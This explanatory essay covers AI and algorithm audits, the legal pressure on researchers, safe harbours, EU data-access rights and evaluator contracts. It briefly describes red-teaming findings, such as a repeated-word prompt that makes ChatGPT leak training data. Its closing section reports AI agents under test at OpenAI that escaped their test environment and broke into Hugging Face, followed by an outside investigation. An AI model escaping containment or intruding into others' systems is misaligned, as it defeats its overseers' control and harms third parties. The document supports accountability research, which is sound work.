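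Amazon responded the day after the follow-up came out. In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, called the research misleading.

Wood's main objection was that the researchers had tested the wrong feature. Amazon's Rekognition has one feature that describes a face (whether it is smiling, wearing glasses, male or female) and another that matches a face against a collection of others. Police use the matching feature to look for suspects, and an error rate for guessing gender doesn't measure how often that feature would pick the wrong person. Wood was right about that, and the researchers had invited the objection by describing what they tested as facial recognition products.

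Buolamwini answered that any system that analyses faces needs checking for bias, and that police can use a system's guess at someone's gender to narrow a search, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. Other researchers defended the study in an open letter. According to DevClass, they said Raji and Buolamwini had not claimed to measure how accurately Rekognition matches faces.

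Wood also complained that the researchers had not disclosed their confidence threshold, and he pointed to the 99% threshold that Amazon recommended to police. Amazon had cited the same figure after the ACLU's test. But the Washington County Sheriff's Office, an Amazon customer, told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office later added that it used Rekognition only for leads and that officers made the decisions.

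The objection about versions is harder to dismiss. Amazon updated Rekognition in November 2018, after the test but before its publication. Amazon then ran its own test on photographs of 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in how accurately it classified gender. With 1,000 women in a group, an error rate close to 31% would have been obvious, so chance doesn't explain the disagreement. The update may have fixed the problem, or Amazon's photographs may have been easier to classify. Buolamwini replied that Amazon had revealed too little about its photographs for anyone to judge, and asked how many customers had switched to the new version.

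No independent body was available to settle this dispute. Wood said that Amazon would welcome the chance to work with NIST on its tests, but that nobody could download Rekognition to test it outside Amazon's cloud.

### Police sales

In April 2019, at least 25 prominent AI researchers, including some from Google, Facebook and Microsoft, asked Amazon to stop selling its facial-recognition technology to police, according to Metz and Singer in *AI experts question Amazon's facial-recognition technology*. Amazon continued these sales for another 14 months.

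In June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition software for a year, in the hope that Congress would pass suitable rules, Fortune (2020) reported. IBM left the face recognition market, and Microsoft promised not to sell to police until there was a federal law. Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021) reported that Amazon had extended the suspension until further notice. Amazon gave no reason, according to the Associated Press.

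The timing suggests that the protests mattered more than any new finding. The audits had already given campaigners evidence, and civil rights groups and politicians had been citing Gender Shades in letters to companies and federal agencies. But accuracy can't have been the only consideration, because Microsoft had already cut its error rate on darker-skinned women to 1.5% and still did not sell the technology to police.

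Amazon's promise was also voluntary, so Amazon could decide what it covered. When the FBI turned out to be working with Rekognition, Amazon denied breaking the promise and said it had only ever applied to police forces conducting criminal investigations, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*. The promise's scope may not have mattered in this case, since Biometric Update notes that reporters could not establish whether the FBI project used face recognition. If the restriction had been a law, outsiders could have cited its text to dispute Amazon's interpretation. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed laws restricting their own city governments' use of face recognition.

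### Which audits lead to consequences

Few audits get this far. *The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability*, a survey of the field by Birhane and colleagues, compares what different kinds of auditor achieve. To find the 341 academic studies, the team went through five years of proceedings from conferences likely to publish audits, and searched two large databases for titles containing words such as "audit", "bias" or "fairness". Outside universities, they picked well-known organisations in each line of work, including two newsrooms, six civil society groups, three law firms and three consultancies. They looked for evidence of impact in the audits themselves and in news stories, and defined impact broadly enough to include press coverage of a neglected harm.

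Journalists had the most impact. Birhane and colleagues link the work of ProPublica and The Markup to a settlement in which the US Department of Justice made Facebook stop using an audience-selection tool for housing advertisements. They also link that work to the end of a liver transplant algorithm that had favoured rich, urban patients.

Civil society groups and legal nonprofits have often won in court or through campaigns. The ACLU obtained an injunction against algorithmic cuts to support for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho. Foxglove helped reverse the algorithmic grading of A-levels, the exams that decide university places in England. Regulators can impose penalties themselves. For example, the UK's Information Commissioner fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

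Birhane and colleagues could rarely tell what consultancies had achieved, because clients keep most of the work private. HireVue stopped using facial analysis after an audit by the consultancy ORCAA, but it announced changes only after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

Most academic audits had no clear consequence beyond publication. Birhane and colleagues think this is largely because publication was the goal. Papers typically measured a disparity without making a specific demand of anyone, and they rarely involved the people affected. Kun concludes from this that an audit needs to state the problem and the goal as well as the method.

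There were exceptions. After an audit of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection used to train and test image software, its creators withdrew it, and LAION later did the same with its own datasets. Gender Shades was also an academic paper, but it named its targets, gave them a deadline and came with a website and a video for the public. Birhane and colleagues conclude that specific targets and demands matter more than whether the auditor works inside or outside the company.

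This is plausible, but the comparison between journalists and academics is lopsided because it sets two of the most successful newsrooms in the field against every academic audit the team could find, including minor ones. A sample of ordinary newspaper stories about algorithms would probably have included many that changed nothing. The academic sample also ended in 2022, and a paper's influence can take years to appear. The search did not cover journals such as *Science* and *Nature*, so it may have missed some influential work. The survey is better evidence that most academic audits have no visible effect than that journalists are several times as effective.

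### Instacart's quick retreat

The Instacart test of 2025 had a named target and a demand anyone could understand, as Birhane and colleagues recommend. The company conceded in 13 days, far sooner than any of the face-analysis companies released an update.

Instacart's repair was easier than IBM's because Instacart could switch off an experiment, while IBM had to build a new model. The people harmed were also Instacart's customers and could shop elsewhere, but a person wrongly matched to a mugshot is not a customer and has no such option. An audit of a system that a government or employer uses on people will therefore usually need the help of a court, a regulator or a political campaign to have the same effect.

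Instacart's quick retreat also had a disadvantage, because no court had to decide whether this kind of pricing was lawful and another shop could still try it. Instacart's announcement also doesn't prove that it fixed the problem. The testers could check by filling the same baskets again, as Raji and Buolamwini did when they retested with the same photographs.

### Do audits make bad systems respectable?

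Some critics think that audits can do harm even when companies act on them. An auditor who shows that a surveillance tool fails on Black women also shows its maker what to fix, and the improved tool will be better at watching Black women. Making the repairs can also do harm. IBM followed Gender Shades with a collection of a million photographs of more varied faces, and credited its "very fruitful relationship" with Buolamwini, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019). IBM took the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and the people in them had not agreed to help train face recognition.

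Critics also worry about how companies might use a good audit result. One witness told the House Oversight Committee in written testimony that weak standards could offer "checkbox certification", which would let a company call its product safe and fair without considering how customers would use it. The witness wanted governments and companies to stop using face recognition in sensitive settings, however well it scored.

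Buolamwini agreed with much of this. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), she told the same committee that people could abuse these tools "regardless of accuracy", and asked Congress to halt police adoption of face recognition until there were proper rules. She supported that request with her audits, noting that the improved products still did worst on women of colour and that even a gap of a few percentage points matters when a system scans millions of people. An auditor can therefore show that a system fails without accepting that a better version should exist. The injunction in Idaho and the end of the liver algorithm show that such evidence can help to stop a system as well as improve it.

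This approach is risky if errors are the main argument against a system, because developers can reduce errors. Microsoft removed most of its system's errors on darker-skinned women in little over a year. Someone who opposes police face recognition because it threatens the freedom to walk down a street unwatched has to make that case separately. Birhane and colleagues accept this and say that some harms, including the chilling effect of surveillance, require moral or rights-based arguments that audits can't provide.

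IBM and Microsoft stopped selling face recognition to police after improving their scores, so better scores have not so far shielded police use of the technology from criticism. Critics have a stronger case against audits that companies commission, because the company can decide what the audit covers, as HireVue did.

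## Legal threats, legal protection and rights to data

Amazon responded to the audit of its face-analysis product with a blog post, and IBM responded with a new model. A company can also stop a study before publication, often without going to court. It can close a researcher's account if it thinks the researcher has broken its terms of service, the contract users accept when they sign up.

### Facebook's privacy defence

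In 2020 Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University (NYU) launched the Ad Observatory to study political advertising on Facebook. Thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook showed them, along with Facebook's short explanation of why they were seeing each one. Facebook already had a public archive of political ads, but it left out most of this targeting information and some of the ads themselves.

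Weeks before that year's presidential election, Facebook told Edelson and McCoy to close the project and delete the data. They refused. In August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to the ad archive's API and to CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread. They had been using both for other research, including work on vaccine misinformation.

Facebook said it was protecting people's privacy. It argued that the extension collected information about people who had never agreed to take part, and it cited its obligations under a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). That settlement resulted from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic's personality quiz had gathered data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never taken the quiz but had a Facebook friend who did.

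Facebook's privacy argument was weak in the case of the Ad Observatory. The people who hadn't agreed to the data collection were advertisers, whose names and pictures appeared on ads they had paid to show to strangers. Mozilla reviewed the extension's code and found that it didn't collect users' personal posts or information about their friends. Samuel Levine, the FTC's acting head of consumer protection, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook then conceded that the settlement had not forced it to close the researchers' accounts.

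Closing the accounts mainly stopped the work by Edelson and McCoy that depended on Facebook's own tools. Volunteers could keep sending in ads because the extension was still in their browsers.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, gave up a similar project even though it had not lost an account or been sued. From March 2020, about 1,500 volunteers installed an add-on that recorded their Instagram feeds. An early analysis suggested that Instagram favoured photographs showing bare skin. Facebook, which owns Instagram, called the research flawed. In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke Instagram's terms and might also break EU data protection law, because volunteers' feeds include other people's posts. AlgorithmWatch replied that its software deleted those people's data as soon as it arrived.

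AlgorithmWatch says Facebook warned of a "more formal engagement" if the two sides couldn't resolve the matter. The group took this as a threat to sue, ended the project in July 2021 and deleted the data. Facebook said it had only wanted the researchers to comply with its terms and carry on. No court considered Facebook's privacy argument, which was stronger here than in the NYU case because the posts came from ordinary users as well as advertisers. AlgorithmWatch might have won, but it decided it couldn't risk a legal fight with a company of that size.

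A company can also shut out every researcher at once by closing an API. X withdrew its free API for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle the following year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). These closures are harder to call retaliation because they don't single anyone out, but they probably ended more studies than account suspensions did.

### Lawsuits and subpoenas

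In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the group that later estimated how many sexualised images Grok had posted. CCDH had published reports on hate speech on X, and X accused it of running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, according to Kolodny, in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. X claimed that CCDH had broken X's terms of service by scraping posts and had used someone else's login for a commercial analytics tool. Because X didn't sue for defamation, it didn't have to prove that anything in the reports was false. It sought compensation for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising.

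Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case on 25 March 2024 (Knight Institute, *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)*, 2024). He wrote that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, had urged dismissal together with the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, arguing that a company shouldn't be able to use a contract claim to recover money it lost because of criticism. X appealed.

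Breyer's ruling gives people who scrape data only limited protection, because his main objection was that X wanted damages for what advertisers did after reading CCDH's reports. A company that sued over harm from the scraping itself, such as overloaded servers, might have a stronger case.

A researcher who wins in one country can still be sued in another. Media Matters, an American media watchdog, reported in November 2023 that ads for major brands were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts on X. X sued Media Matters in Texas and, through subsidiaries, in Ireland and Singapore. A judge in California blocked the Irish case, but an appeals court lifted the block in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*).

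Politicians can also apply legal pressure. In 2023 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, the group that found suspected child abuse images in the LAION-5B dataset, on the theory that its research on disinformation amounted to censorship. Under pressure from that inquiry and private lawsuits, the observatory lost its funding and leaders and eventually wound down, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Marco Rubio, et al* (2026).

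A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. It doesn't accuse the recipient of anything, but answering one can be expensive. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. They included Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, and the Midas Project, a very small watchdog that tracks whether AI companies keep their promises.

OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit at the time by Elon Musk, a co-founder who was trying to stop it from restructuring as a more conventional business. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating with the groups that opposed the restructuring. Encode had filed a brief in the case supporting Musk's position.

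As a defendant, OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Musk was paying its critics, but some of its demands went well beyond that. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI had asked for his private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for its communications with journalists and former OpenAI employees about the restructuring. Both groups denied taking Musk's money. Johnston also said insurers had then declined to cover his organisation, which shows how a demand for documents can hurt a small group even if it has nothing to hide.

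### Is breaking the terms of service a crime?

In 2016 the ACLU sued the US government over the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act on behalf of Christian Sandvig and several other researchers. Sandvig had already worried about the law when he helped propose algorithm audits. The law makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. If breaking a website's terms counts as exceeding authorised access, anyone who opens a fake account for an audit could go to prison.

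Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, who later audited pymetrics, were among the plaintiffs in *Sandvig v. Barr*. They wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by posting fake jobs and inventing candidates. In March 2020, Judge John Bates ruled that the plan would not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because breaking a public website's terms is not a crime by itself. Otherwise, he reasoned, website owners could decide what counts as a crime. He then dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution.

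Other courts didn't have to follow Bates, but the Supreme Court moved in the same direction a year later. *Van Buren v. United States* concerned a police officer who took money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use. The court held that he hadn't violated the Act, because it applies to people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not to people who misuse the parts they may enter. The court left open whether a contract alone, without a password or other technical barrier, can put something off limits.

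In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy helps someone looking for a flaw that leaks passwords more than someone testing whether a chatbot produces racist output. Harley Geiger, a specialist in security law, pointed to this gap at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). He argued that legal protection should explicitly cover research on bias, discrimination and harmful outputs.

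*Sandvig v. Barr* reduced the risk of prison for researchers who use fake accounts, but companies can still close those accounts or sue for breach of contract.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from punishment. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers for two kinds. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules, such as protecting users' privacy and reporting dangerous flaws before publishing them. A technical safe harbour would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

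Researchers need both kinds because a promise not to sue is of little use to someone whose account is banned on the first day of a study. Reid Southen, a concept artist, found in late 2023 that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned his account, and banned him again when he opened new ones to continue. He still published his results, having already collected much of his evidence.

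The technical promise is also harder for a company to keep. A researcher checking whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon sends it the same questions as a person who wants the weapon, and an automated filter can't tell the two people apart. Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, decide which researchers get protection. They also suggested an appeals process in which a company gives reasons for a suspension and the researcher can show that the work was legitimate.

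Criminals might claim to be researchers to get legal protection. University vetting would reduce this risk, and the legal promise would cover only people who had followed the rules, so it would do little to protect someone who used a model to harm people. But vetting also favours researchers with well-known employers. Southen, an artist working on his own, might have found it hard to qualify.

Longpre and a larger group followed this with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which covers what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. In 2023 a team that included Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind discovered that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it output parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. But developers often build models in similar ways, and many products run on somebody else's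 model, so a flaw like this can affect companies the researcher has never heard of. At the Stanford workshop, Carlini said it isn't clear whom to tell in such cases.

Longpre and colleagues recommended a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports from anyone and protect the people who send them, and a coordination centre that passes each report to every company it concerns. Software security has had similar arrangements for decades. These arrangements work better for defects that engineers can fix, such as leaks of training data, than for findings about deliberate company practices, such as Instacart's pricing experiment.

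So far, developers have promised the most legal protection to people who report security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic both have disclosure policies that offer good-faith security researchers protection from legal action. But when OpenAI started paying for bug reports in 2023, it excluded problems with the content of a model's answers, which most accountability researchers study. In 2024, Anthropic began paying invited researchers to find ways around its models' safeguards. Companies can end these voluntary programmes, and if a programme is by invitation, the company also chooses who tests its products. Researchers can get more generous terms by signing a contract, but it may add its own conditions.

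### The visa case

Facebook's treatment of Edelson and McCoy prompted researchers to form the Coalition for Independent Technology Research in 2022 to defend people who study technology companies. The coalition has roughly 500 individual and organisational members in 47 countries. Its most important lawsuit so far is against the US government.

In May 2025 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that he would deny visas to foreign officials who censored Americans. An internal memorandum gave the examples of fining American platforms and threatening to arrest people for their posts. In December, the State Department told consular officers to review the work histories of applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire foreign workers. It told them to look for grounds to refuse anyone who had worked on fact-checking, content moderation, misinformation or "trust and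 safety".

Later that month, Rubio barred five Europeans from the country. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had warned Musk about illegal content on X. The other four worked for nonprofits and included Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive. Ahmed was already a lawful permanent resident of the United States, and Rubio declared him deportable. In a separate case, Ahmed obtained a court order against his detention. The activities the department cited as complicity in censorship included a report on hate speech and a petition to give researchers access to platforms' data.

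The coalition sued in March 2026. By then, some foreign members had asked it to remove their names from its website, and others wouldn't sign its report on the state of the field. It had stopped holding events in the United States. It also split its annual summit in two so that nobody had to cross a border, and the split cost tens of thousands of dollars.

The government argued that the May announcement concerned only visas and that the decision to deport Ahmed was a separate, individual one, so there was no single policy to challenge. It said the coalition had suffered no real injury, since its members had chosen to stay away out of anxiety. It also said that courts should defer to the executive on immigration and foreign affairs, and that it was targeting only people who helped foreign governments censor Americans. Its lawyer told the judge that someone who simply argued for content moderation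 and had no connection to a foreign government had "nothing to fear from this policy".

Judge James Boasberg ruled against the government on 14 July 2026. Rubio had cited the aims of the May policy in his memorandum to justify deporting Ahmed, so Boasberg treated the measures as a single policy. He also found that the government had not connected any of the four nonprofit leaders to a foreign government's use of power. When Boasberg pressed the government's lawyer on this, the lawyer said that he didn't have the full records and that it would be unfair to judge the policy by those five people.

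Boasberg concluded that the policy probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because it punished one side of a debate. A foreign researcher who wanted less moderation would have had no comparable reason to worry. Boasberg accepted that the government may respond to foreign officials who use their powers to silence Americans, and described Breton's case as harder to decide than the others.

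Boasberg's order suspends the policy for everyone, not only the coalition's members, while the case continues. He didn't order the government to admit anyone, and he didn't decide whether it could deport Ahmed on other grounds. He also declined to issue the broad protective order the coalition wanted, which would have restricted the government's use of information from the lawsuit and barred retaliation against people who took part. In late October 2026 the two sides were still arguing about what his order covers, and the Knight Institute's page on the case, *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), listed no appeal.

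### The right to data in the EU

A safe harbour protects researchers who already have a way to get data. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by giving some researchers a right to receive it. Article 40 offers them two routes to data from very large online platforms and search engines, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Internal data, Article 40(4) |
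|---|---|---|
| What researchers can get | Data that is publicly accessible on the service | Data that only the company holds |
| Who can apply | Researchers, including those at nonprofits | Researchers affiliated with a research organisation |
| Who decides | The company | A national regulator |
| Independence | No commercial interests, and disclosed funding | The same |

AlgorithmWatch and several other groups used the public route, for example, to ask platforms including Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X for a daily list of the most viral posts in each EU country. The platforms could accept or reject the request themselves, although the Act requires them to provide public data "without undue delay". Oliver Marsh, head of technology research at AlgorithmWatch, said the groups were prepared to challenge a refusal.

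The route to internal data opened in late October 2025, after the European Commission adopted detailed rules for it (a delegated act) in July. AlgorithmWatch applied in the first week to study how Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results, affect news sites. If people read the summary and don't click through, the sites lose readers and income. AlgorithmWatch asked for data on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google's page. Volunteers with a browser extension could provide a rough estimate, but only Google has the figures for all its users.

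An application like this goes through several steps.

1. The researchers check whether public data would answer their question. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish media regulator, requires them to do this first.
2. They link the question to a "systemic risk" in the EU. The Act's list of these risks includes the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, to children and to fundamental rights. AlgorithmWatch chose the risk to media pluralism.
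3. They apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator responsible for the Act. A German group can apply at home, but its coordinator only makes an initial assessment before passing the application to the country where the company has its EU base, according to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*. Google's base is in Ireland, so Coimisiún na Meán makes the decision.
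4. The Irish regulator checks the researchers against seven conditions. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, and be able to keep the data secure. The data must be necessary and proportionate to the purpose, the study must help people understand or reduce systemic risks in the EU, and the researchers must commit to publishing the results free of charge.
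5. If the researchers pass, the regulator sends Google a formal request for the data. Google then has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. It has to suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides.

The requirement to disclose funding lets the regulator and readers see who is paying for a study, but it doesn't by itself prevent a funder from influencing the work. The requirement to be independent of commercial interests would exclude a consultant hired by a rival search company to embarrass Google. Both requirements also apply to public data (European Commission, 2025).

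### The fine on X

The Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). It issued its first fine under the Act, about $140 million, to X on 5 December 2025 for breaking several transparency rules. One of X's violations was banning eligible researchers from scraping its public data. EU law therefore gives these researchers more protection than CCDH's lawyers had to argue for, which was only that X couldn't claim damages for scraping.

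Rubio called the fine "an attack on all American tech platforms and the American people", and his department acted against Ahmed and the others within three weeks. European researchers who asked for data under Article 40 could therefore have risked their US visas, at least until Boasberg suspended the policy.

Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026) reported that on 16 July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its obligations on transparency and researchers' access, and gave the company six months to carry it out. The deadline is therefore mid-January 2027. X had earlier refused AlgorithmWatch's request for data on "nudify" apps, so a similar request after the deadline would be a simple test of whether the plan has worked.

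### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first time it had applied the Act's strictest rules to an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. The Commission also designated Reddit and Roblox that day, bringing the number of designated services to 28, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026).

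From January 2027, researchers will be able to use both Article 40 routes to study ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest studying how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. OpenAI will also have to assess the risks of its service, pay for independent audits and publish an archive of the ads it shows.

The internal route will probably matter more for ChatGPT than the public one, because each ChatGPT answer normally reaches only one person, unlike Grok's posts on X. A vetted researcher could ask OpenAI how often people seek voting advice before a European election, and a regulator would decide whether the company must provide the figure. Researchers couldn't get the same figure from Anthropic this way, because Claude isn't on the list.

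However, the Commission may not be able to require much data about ordinary chats, because it designated ChatGPT as a search engine and many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess, but this is unsettled. A study of how ChatGPT responds to a suicidal teenager, for example, might depend on whether the regulator accepts that argument.

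### Slow and narrow access

Coordinators had received 49 applications for internal data by 19 May 2026, mostly for data from social media platforms (European Commission, 2026). Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said in a talk in Hamburg on 16 September that the coordinators had not yet approved any (summarised in Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine had written earlier that month that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study AI Overviews, but they may have meant only that it had applied. If Weller was right, AlgorithmWatch had been waiting for more than ten months, and Google may have changed AI Overviews many times since it applied.

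Some of the delay comes from caution that researchers should want. Internal data can reveal what people searched for or watched in private, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal showed the harm that can result when an academic mishandles such data. Regulators question applicants over several rounds and expect a data management plan, a privacy assessment and compliance with international security standards. A large university has staff who can prepare all this, but a small nonprofit may not. A team comparing several platforms must also apply separately for each one.

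Companies and researchers also disagree about what counts as "data". Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier* that neither the Act nor the delegated act defines the word. She analysed ten submissions that companies made while the Commission was drafting the rules. Booking.com and Amazon wanted "data" to mean only raw, quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta said that companies shouldn't have to create data they don't already have, for instance by building new tools to record it.

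A preamble to the delegated act is broader, with examples that include internal documents, records of changes to moderation rules, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows users different versions of a product and compares how they behave. Instacart's pricing program was such an experiment, and the testers would have learned far more from its results than they did from their screenshots. Companies also have to publish catalogues of the data they hold, which should help researchers request the right data. Zalando, a clothes retailer, listed A/B tests in its catalogue, whereas Meta and Google mostly pointed to datasets and APIs they already offered.

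Meta's objection is the most reasonable of these, because building a new recording system for every study could be expensive. But a narrow definition would let a company avoid scrutiny by never measuring a harm.

Article 40 covers only systemic risks in the EU. Researchers can apply from anywhere, but an American team couldn't use it to study how ChatGPT answers questions about voting in Michigan unless the study also helped explain a European risk. Article 40 also covers only very large platforms and search engines, which leaves out systems like COMPAS, Rotterdam's fraud model and HireVue's software.

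### Britain's plan

The UK has no equivalent right yet, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the government power to create one for research on online safety. In September 2026 a taskforce led by academics at Sheffield and Cambridge published its advice on how to proceed, summarised in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026). The taskforce found that platforms had restricted or withdrawn many of the tools researchers relied on, and concluded that no single replacement could meet every need.

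The taskforce recommended improving three routes to data at once, including scraping and data donation. For scraping, it wants regulators to publish clearer guidance for public-interest research. Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, adds that a statutory safe harbour could follow later. For data donation, the method Mozilla used to study YouTube, the taskforce wants a standard process, which would have helped AlgorithmWatch when it had to defend its Instagram project.

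The third and most ambitious route is for Britain to set up an independent body by law that would approve researchers and give them secure access to platforms' data. In the EU, researchers apply to a regulator for each study and then wait for the company to hand over the data. The British body would be a permanent point of contact for researchers and platforms. It might be faster because it could approve a researcher once and reuse the same secure systems, but nobody has yet decided who would pay for it or how it would work with the platforms.

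The guidance on scraping could come much sooner, because British researchers already know how to scrape and regulators have the power to advise them. It would make universities less nervous about approving scraping studies, but it wouldn't stop a platform from blocking a scraper or closing a researcher's account, as Facebook did to Edelson and McCoy.

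## Access granted by developers and the conditions attached

A researcher who works with a company's permission has much less reason to fear lawsuits and account bans. The company gives the researcher access to systems that outsiders can't normally reach. In return, it usually decides what the researcher may study, for how long, and which employees they may talk to. It also asks for confidentiality and to review the findings before publication.

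### Meta's 2020 election studies

Before the 2020 US election, Facebook (now Meta) agreed to work with 17 outside academics to study its influence on voters. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team. Meta didn't pay the academics, who registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the text of the papers. Meta could object to a passage only on legal or privacy grounds.

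In one experiment, Meta took a random group of users who had agreed to take part and showed them posts in chronological order instead of ranking them by algorithm. After three months, their political attitudes had not measurably changed, although they spent less time on the platform and saw more content from untrustworthy sources. Researchers could run a similar experiment with volunteers who use a browser extension, but probably not with as many people or on phones.

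Michael Wagner, a communication researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, followed the project as its independent observer. He wrote in *Science* in July 2023, when the first papers came out, that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but he called the academics' position "independence by permission" and did not think the project should be a model for others. Only Meta's employees could work with the raw data. The academics were free to write what they liked about the results, but they depended on those employees to explain what data existed, so they could not easily ask about data they didn't know Meta had.

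A later dispute showed how much such background knowledge can matter. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had taken temporary emergency measures around the election. As a result, the algorithm that the experiment used for comparison spread less untrustworthy news than usual for part of the study. The original team stood by its results and replied that it had warned readers they might not hold for other periods or versions of the algorithm. That is a fair defence, but many people had read the paper as a judgement on Facebook's algorithm in general.

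### Testing models under contract

AI developers have usually offered outside evaluators less access than Meta offered its academics. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators often get days instead of weeks. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive the people who build them, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, as did the UK government's AI Security Institute.

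OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with the organisations that test its models before release. The agreements required these organisations to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Results of tests on unreleased models were OpenAI's confidential information, even though the assessors had produced them. The contract terms were also confidential.

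OpenAI said it checked drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that it never made payment depend on the results. Several assessors published after this review, including METR on GPT-5 and Apollo on o1. But the published clause didn't limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing approval, and an assessor who couldn't discuss the contract would have had trouble telling anyone about a refusal.

Developers have good reasons for some of these conditions. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who can retrain a model or inspect its safety filters learns how to get around them, and a leak would help criminals do the same. Evaluators who work for several companies might also accidentally pass trade secrets between them. Other industries handle similar risks with temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and logs of who opened which file. These precautions don't require the company to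 approve the evaluator's conclusions.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then brought in outsiders to examine how the agents had behaved.

Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt conducted the investigation described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, joined them as a METR contractor. The three worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and had seven agreed questions to answer.

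OpenAI could redact the investigators' report before publication, so they stated at the top that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Readers can't tell whether a missing passage matters, so a statement from someone who has read it is useful, although they still have to trust that person.

A developer that sets the dates of an incident can also leave out earlier warning signs or later consequences, even if it redacts nothing. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, according to Wijk and colleagues, but Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a shorter post with the same title, says OpenAI had defined the incident as 7–13 July. The investigators could still examine the days before OpenAI's period began.

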